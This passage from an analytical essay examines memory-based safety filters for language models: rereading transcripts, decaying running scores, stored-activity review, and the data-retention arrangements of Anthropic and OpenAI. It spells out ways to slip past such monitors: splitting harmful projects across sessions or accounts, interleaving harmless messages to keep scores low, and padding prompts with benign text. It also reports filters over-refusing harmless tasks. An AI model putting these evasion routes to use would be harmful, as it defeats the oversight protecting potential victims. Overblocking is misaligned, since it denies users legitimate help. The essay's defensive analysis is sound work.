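The test included no harmless tasks, so some of the improvement could come from a tendency to flag longer texts. The filters also received only the steps, joined together, without the agent's responses. A filter might do better on a real conversation in which those responses reveal what is happening.

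A session's history can contain enough information to judge it. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a general language model that read full transcripts ranked every harmful test session above every harmless one. The filters in *AgentHazard* may therefore have performed poorly because of how developers trained them, not because of a limit on what any filter could learn from a conversation.

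Even a filter that reads the whole conversation keeps no memory of earlier ones. The formal argument therefore still applies to two users whose current conversations match but whose earlier ones differ. The objection holds for projects within one conversation, provided that the filter uses the history well, but not for projects spread over several.

### Whether the main model makes up for it

A second objection is that the main model reads the conversation even when the filter doesn't. If the filter allows a message that completes a harmful project, the model can still recognise the project and refuse.

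Isak and Dressman's results suggest that seeing the conversation history helps. Attempts succeeded about 30% less often when the model could read the earlier tasks in the same conversation than when each task was in a separate session. But even with the history, more than one in four attempts succeeded, and in separate sessions the model, like the filter, can't see the history.

Feng and colleagues found that some models miss harmful projects split across requests much more often than others. They ran several openly available models in Claude Code and had another model judge the complete record of each task. The share of tasks that ended in harmful behaviour ranged from 20.4% for Qwen2.5 72B to 82.9% for GLM-4.6. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's own models, and they designed the tasks to hide harm in routine work, so these rates don't apply to every model or to ordinary use. Still,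 a provider can't assume its model will catch whatever a filter without memory misses.

The objection also covers only one of the two errors, allowing a harmful message. The main model can still refuse the forger after the filter allows the message, but it can't help the conservator once the filter blocks her question about arsenic.

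## How a filter is given memory, and what it costs

A provider can give a filter memory in three ways. The filter can reread the whole conversation whenever the user sends a message, or keep a running score that rises with each suspicious message. The provider can also store activity from many sessions and search it for patterns.

| Method | What the provider has to keep | What the method can take into account |
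|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Nothing beyond the conversation itself | Every word of the current conversation |
| Running score | One number per session | How suspicious each earlier message looked, but not what it said |
| Reviewing stored activity | Prompts and answers, for days or weeks | Patterns across sessions, and sometimes across accounts |

### Rereading the conversation

The main model already receives the earlier messages, so a provider can pass the same text to the filter without storing anything new. The filter can then base its verdict on the forger's stated plan or the conservator's explanation.

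The cost is computation. When the user sends message number t, the filter reads t messages, so over a session of n messages it reads a total of

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

If all messages are equally long, a filter that rereads the whole session with each new message reads 210 messages' worth of text in a 20-message session instead of 20. In a 50-message session, it reads 1,275 instead of 50. A provider can avoid much of this repetition by saving the filter's intermediate results for text it has already processed. A linear probe adds even less work.

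### Keeping a running score

A running score replaces the text of earlier messages with a single number. Suppose a classifier gives each message a score r_t between 0 and 1, and the filter updates the session's score S_t like this:

S_t = 0.9 · S_(t−1) + r_t

The filter blocks a message if its own score reaches 0.5 or if the session's score reaches 1.5. If a user sends a series of messages that each score 0.3, none reaches the single-message limit, but the session's score rises:

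0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03, 1.23, 1.41, 1.57

The filter therefore blocks the seventh message. A stateless filter with the same 0.5 limit would allow all seven, and every one after that.

Multiplying the old score by 0.9 makes earlier messages count for less over time. Without this decay, even a harmless session would eventually reach the limit. For example, 75 messages that each scored 0.02 would add up to 1.5, but with the decay their total never exceeds 0.2.

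This decay also lets some harmful sessions through. If every message has the same score r, the session's score approaches 10r, so a user whose messages all score below 0.15 never reaches the limit. Harmless messages between riskier ones also keep the session's score down. If a user alternates between messages that score 0.3 and messages that score 0, the filter doesn't block anything until the 29th message. If two messages that score 0 follow each one that scores 0.3, it never blocks anything. A provider can catch more of these sessions by lowering the session limit or slowing the decay, but either change also blocks more harmless sessions.

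Suppose a toxicology student asks seven questions about poisons for an exam, and each scores 0.3. The filter blocks her seventh question too. The formula receives only the scores, so it can't distinguish her session from an attacker's with the same scores. The stateless filter would have allowed all seven questions, so memory caused this false positive.

The student also cannot lower her score by explaining herself, because no message can score below zero. At best, an innocent explanation adds nothing while the old score decays. A classifier that read the whole conversation before scoring each message could give her questions lower scores, but the filter would then have to reread the conversation as well as keep a score. Verified access could also help by confirming that she is a student.

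### A test of running scores

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a more elaborate running score for conversations that become harmful although no single message looks dangerous. After each exchange, the monitor measures three things:

- **Drift in meaning:** how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening purpose. The monitor compares embeddings of the two.
- **Accumulated disclosures:** how much the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. More sensitive facts count for more, and the measure rises faster as the facts approach a complete profile.
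- **Softening refusals:** whether the model has refused or hedged less often over the last few turns.

The simplest version puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them with fixed weights:

score = 0.35 · drift + 0.45 · disclosures + 0.20 · softening

Suppose drift is 0.2, disclosures are 0.6, and softening is 0.5, meaning the refusal rate isn't changing. The score is 0.07 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.44, just below the suggested warning level of 0.45. If the model then reveals another fact and disclosures rise to 0.7, the score reaches 0.485 and triggers a warning. The researchers recommend starting with a warning and a question about the user's purpose, then adding further checks or switching to a more cautious model, and ending the session only if the risk persists.

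They also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the three measures with other information, such as the length of each answer. A variant, CRA-Net DA, has extra training meant to stop it from relying on features specific to one kind of misuse.

The main test used 1,200 artificial sessions, each with eight user messages. Half were harmful: the user divided a forbidden project into parts, wore down the model's refusals or gathered facts about a person. The other half were harmless sessions on matching topics. The equal lengths matter because in CoSafe, an older collection, every session with a gradual attack had three user messages and every other session had one, so a program could separate the two groups perfectly just by counting messages.

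The artificial sessions came from a small set of templates, so the researchers used a language model to reword them for a second edition. The table gives results on 240 test sessions from each edition. To measure false-positive rates, the researchers set each threshold to catch 90% of harmful sessions in a separate group.

| Monitor | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, reworded | False-positive rate, reworded |
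|---|---|---|---|
| Highest drift in the session | 0.553 | 0.616 | 70.8% |
| Weighted sum of the three measures | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum did little better than chance. CRA-Net performed very well until the wording changed, which suggests that it had partly learned the templates. CRA-Net DA handled the new wording better, but it still wrongly flagged more than one in six harmless sessions.

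Rereading the full transcript worked better than any of the running scores. Two small filter models, Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard 0.6B, also read full transcripts from a larger set with five kinds of misuse, and both had an AUROC above 0.99.

The study doesn't show how much better a filter with memory performs than a stateless one. The researchers label the drift baseline stateless, but drift depends on how the session began, so the baseline uses memory too. A fair comparison would need an ordinary classifier that scored each message alone, which the study didn't include.

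### How early the monitor responds

On the original sessions, CRA-Net crossed its threshold with an average of 1.83 of the eight turns left. CRA-Net DA did so with 3.65 left, but it wrongly flagged 29.2% of harmless sessions, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net. In the template for divided projects, the last message asks the model to combine the parts. A warning two turns earlier could prevent the model from combining them, but it would already have supplied most of them. The paper also defines detection time another way, counting from the turn at which the harmful pattern begins, so these averages are hard to compare with results from other studies.

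### False alarms on ordinary conversations

The researchers also ran the monitors on 1,000 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection. With thresholds from the reworded sessions, CRA-Net wrongly flagged 20% and CRA-Net DA flagged none. With thresholds from the original sessions, the published error rates conflict. The text gives 11.6% for CRA-Net and 0% for CRA-Net DA, while a table gives 0% and 60%, respectively.

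CRA-Net DA's false alarm rate was also very sensitive to the threshold. After training on five kinds of misuse, it flagged all 1,000 ordinary conversations at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The researchers recommend 0.492, at which it also caught every harmful test session. But they chose that threshold using the same 1,000 conversations, so the lack of false alarms isn't an independent result. A service whose harmless conversations scored slightly higher could have far more false alarms.

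A similar problem appeared in a test on attacks written by people, which combined 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe with 222 ordinary conversations of the same length. CRA-Net, trained only on artificial sessions, ranked the sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold set on artificial sessions, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. A provider would have had to choose a new threshold before using it.

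Llama Guard's AUROC fell to 0.695 on the same conversations, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. The paper also gives Qwen3Guard a false-positive rate of 100% at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks. Qwen3Guard's two figures can't both be right, because a filter that flags every harmless conversation at that threshold couldn't have such a high AUROC.

CRA-Net did worst on kinds of misuse missing from its training data. When it was trained without the sessions about gathering facts on a person, its AUROC on them was 0.000, meaning it scored every harmful session below every harmless one. The harmless sessions concerned historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more real names, which the monitor counted as disclosures. Training on more kinds of misuse raised the average AUROC on an unfamiliar kind, but only to 0.647 for CRA-Net DA.

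A running score is meant to be faster than rereading the transcript, but the current software saves little time on short sessions. CRA-Net itself takes only 0.2 milliseconds per eight-turn session. Calculating the three measures, however, takes 73 milliseconds per turn in a session of that length and 1,743 milliseconds per turn in a 128-turn session, because the software recalculates them from the beginning each time. Llama Guard took 84 milliseconds to read an eight-turn transcript, although it may have run on different hardware. Better software could make the running score much faster.

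### When more text misleads the filter

More text can also turn a filter's correct verdicts into wrong ones. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's prompt to help the model answer. The researchers attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful prompts and compared the verdicts of five filters with and without the passages. Three of the filters were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models instructed to act as filters.

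The passages didn't make the prompts less harmful, but they changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average. In 72% of these cases, a filter that had correctly flagged the prompt now allowed it. Llama Guard 4 changed the most verdicts, 24%. About 90% of its changes were of this kind, so it newly allowed about 22% of all the harmful prompts.

On 1,569 harmless prompts that look dangerous, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two-thirds of these changes corrected a wrong block. Harmless text seems to push filters towards "safe" whatever the prompt, which helps attackers as well as people with innocent questions.

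One passage changed nearly as many verdicts as ten did, so length doesn't seem to be the main cause. Relevance doesn't fully explain the effect either, because random passages also changed verdicts. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes for three of the five filters, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Making the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced its rate of changed verdicts by only about half a percentage point.

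The filters made similar mistakes when they checked answers. The passages changed 8.4% of those verdicts, and 64% of the 150 changes examined by hand were for the worse.

The study used Wikipedia passages rather than earlier messages, so it doesn't directly test memory. But a filter that rereads a long, mostly harmless conversation might make the same mistake, and an attacker could add harmless messages to cause it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports one result that counts against this concern. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard both perfectly ranked a set of harmful sessions in which long harmless messages surround the harmful one. However, those sessions had only eight user messages, and the test used a smaller Llama Guard model than the ones She and colleagues studied.

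### A memory of past attacks

A filter can also look up text that helps it judge a prompt. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with a store of past cases. Each entry describes a type of attack, the conditions that justify blocking, and similar but harmless requests that the filter should allow. When a prompt arrives, the filter finds entries with a similar method, discards those that don't apply, and uses the rest to decide whether to block the prompt.

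Such a store, sometimes called a memory, holds general lessons about attacks. It doesn't track what happens in a session, and the filter still judges one prompt at a time. The store works more like training data that the system can update without retraining.

Memory may help a filter make fewer wrong blocks. In a test with tasks for AI agents, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, depending on the type of attack. Other filters with a store of past cases refused 28% to 53%, and filters with fixed knowledge refused 73% to 85%. Choi and colleagues attribute Membrane's lower rate to the harmless half of each entry, because a store that contains only attacks makes a filter more likely to refuse anything similar. Even a 7% refusal rate for harmless tasks would be far too high for most services.

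For the main tests, the researchers filled Membrane's store in advance and left it unchanged. They also let the store grow while Membrane faced a type of attack missing from the original store, which improved the F1 score in 11 of 12 tests. Membrane can therefore adapt to new methods of attack, but it can't detect a project split into harmless-looking messages.

### Storing activity for 30 days

The current conversation doesn't show a project spread over several sessions, so a provider has to keep some record of the earlier ones. Since Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic's policy has been to keep all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. The policy originally covered even business customers who had previously had "zero data retention", under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. It also applied on other companies' cloud services. Customers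 who wanted to keep zero retention could still use older Claude models.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. Stored data would help it detect new kinds of attack, including ones spread across many requests, and would help it find and reduce false positives. The second matters to blocked users because a provider that deletes every prompt can't check later whether its blocks were right.

Automated systems search the stored data separately from the prompt filter, and what they find affects the filter's later verdicts only if the provider acts on it, for example by applying a more sensitive filter to the account. The 30-day retention period limits how far back the search can go. If someone sends two halves of a project five weeks apart, the first half will normally have been deleted before the second arrives.

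Anthropic promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything but safety, and to log every time a person looks at it. According to the company's *Covered Models*, automated systems review the data by default, and it is deleted after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* adds that only a limited group of approved reviewers can see flagged data and that their tools prevent them from exporting it. JetStream, which sells security products, warns that these protections still fall short of zero retention for organisations bound by medical, legal or financial confidentiality.

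### Customers' objections

Many businesses objected to the retention requirement. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. She writes that storing the data would violate privacy rules, while Anthropic says only that many customers found retention difficult.

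Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a company lets another business store its data, it may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Some companies also work under rules that limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and even a careful reviewer at Anthropic counts as an outsider.

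On September 1, Anthropic announced a system that moves the stored data to the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can control the encryption keys. Automated systems still search recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details, but they send their alerts to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the data. Anthropic planned to phase the system in during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

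In the same announcement, Anthropic says that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is "not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse. Yet under this interim arrangement, it accepted that weakness for eligible customers for several months. It may have judged the risk acceptable because it knows who these customers are, but someone could still steal their login details.

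The new system also shifts some costs to customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers who store their own data pay their cloud provider to store and move it. They also need staff to investigate the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank probably has a team for this already, but a small clinic may not.

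Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, for instance if an intruder uses a stolen account or an AI agent starts causing damage. It works badly if the people running the company are misusing the model, because the warning would go to them. Anthropic doesn't explain what it would learn in that case.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on August 19. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives an alert that gives only the type and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can act on the alert, but its staff can't read the prompts unless the customer chooses to share them. This deals better with a dishonest customer, but OpenAI may have to decide whether to restrict an account without seeing the evidence.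 An honest customer that triggers a false alarm might have to reveal confidential material to show that it did nothing wrong.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its existing safety systems for customers with zero retention judge each interaction on its own. The criticism of filters without memory therefore applied to the systems used for some of its most security-conscious customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the new system with early customers. At the time of the announcement, the company planned to begin a wider rollout in September. Neither company's announcement includes test results, so it isn't clear how much misuse these systems catch or how many false alarms they raise.

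### Suspicion that follows a user

Memory can make one wrong judgment affect later ones. Suppose the filter blocks the toxicology student's seventh question when her session's score is 1.57, and her next message scores 0.1. The new session score is 0.9 × 1.57 + 0.1, or about 1.51, so the filter blocks that message too. It would have easily allowed the same message at the start of a session.

She can clear her score by starting a new session, unless the score is tied to her account. If she stopped after six questions with a score of 1.41 and returned the next day to ask a seventh, a filter that carried over the score would block it, and she would have no way of knowing that the previous day's revision was the reason. A provider could reduce this problem by letting the score fall with time as well as with each message, but an attacker could then wait for it to fall.

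Shared accounts make the problem worse. If seven students share an account and each asks a question that scores 0.3, the filter blocks the seventh student's question, although she has asked only one. The same could happen on a larger scale at a company whose employees use the model through one account.

An attacker can avoid building up a high score by opening another account. Twelve messages that score 0.3 each would trigger a block if they came from one account, but if they are split evenly between two, neither account's score rises above 1.41. An honest user has less reason to open a second account and may not realise that the first has a score. The score can therefore burden honest users more than the people it is meant to stop.

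To detect activity spread over several accounts, a provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Shared payment details or a shared network address can help, but colleagues in one office may share both. If the provider wrongly links their accounts, it combines their scores as if they were one person. If it requires each user to prove their identity, it makes fewer of these mistakes but has to collect more personal data.

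Linking may be even harder when customers store the data themselves. Anthropic says its new system can monitor activity across sessions and accounts, but doesn't say whether it can compare data held by different customers. No provider's records include what users ask another company's model or a model running on their own computer.
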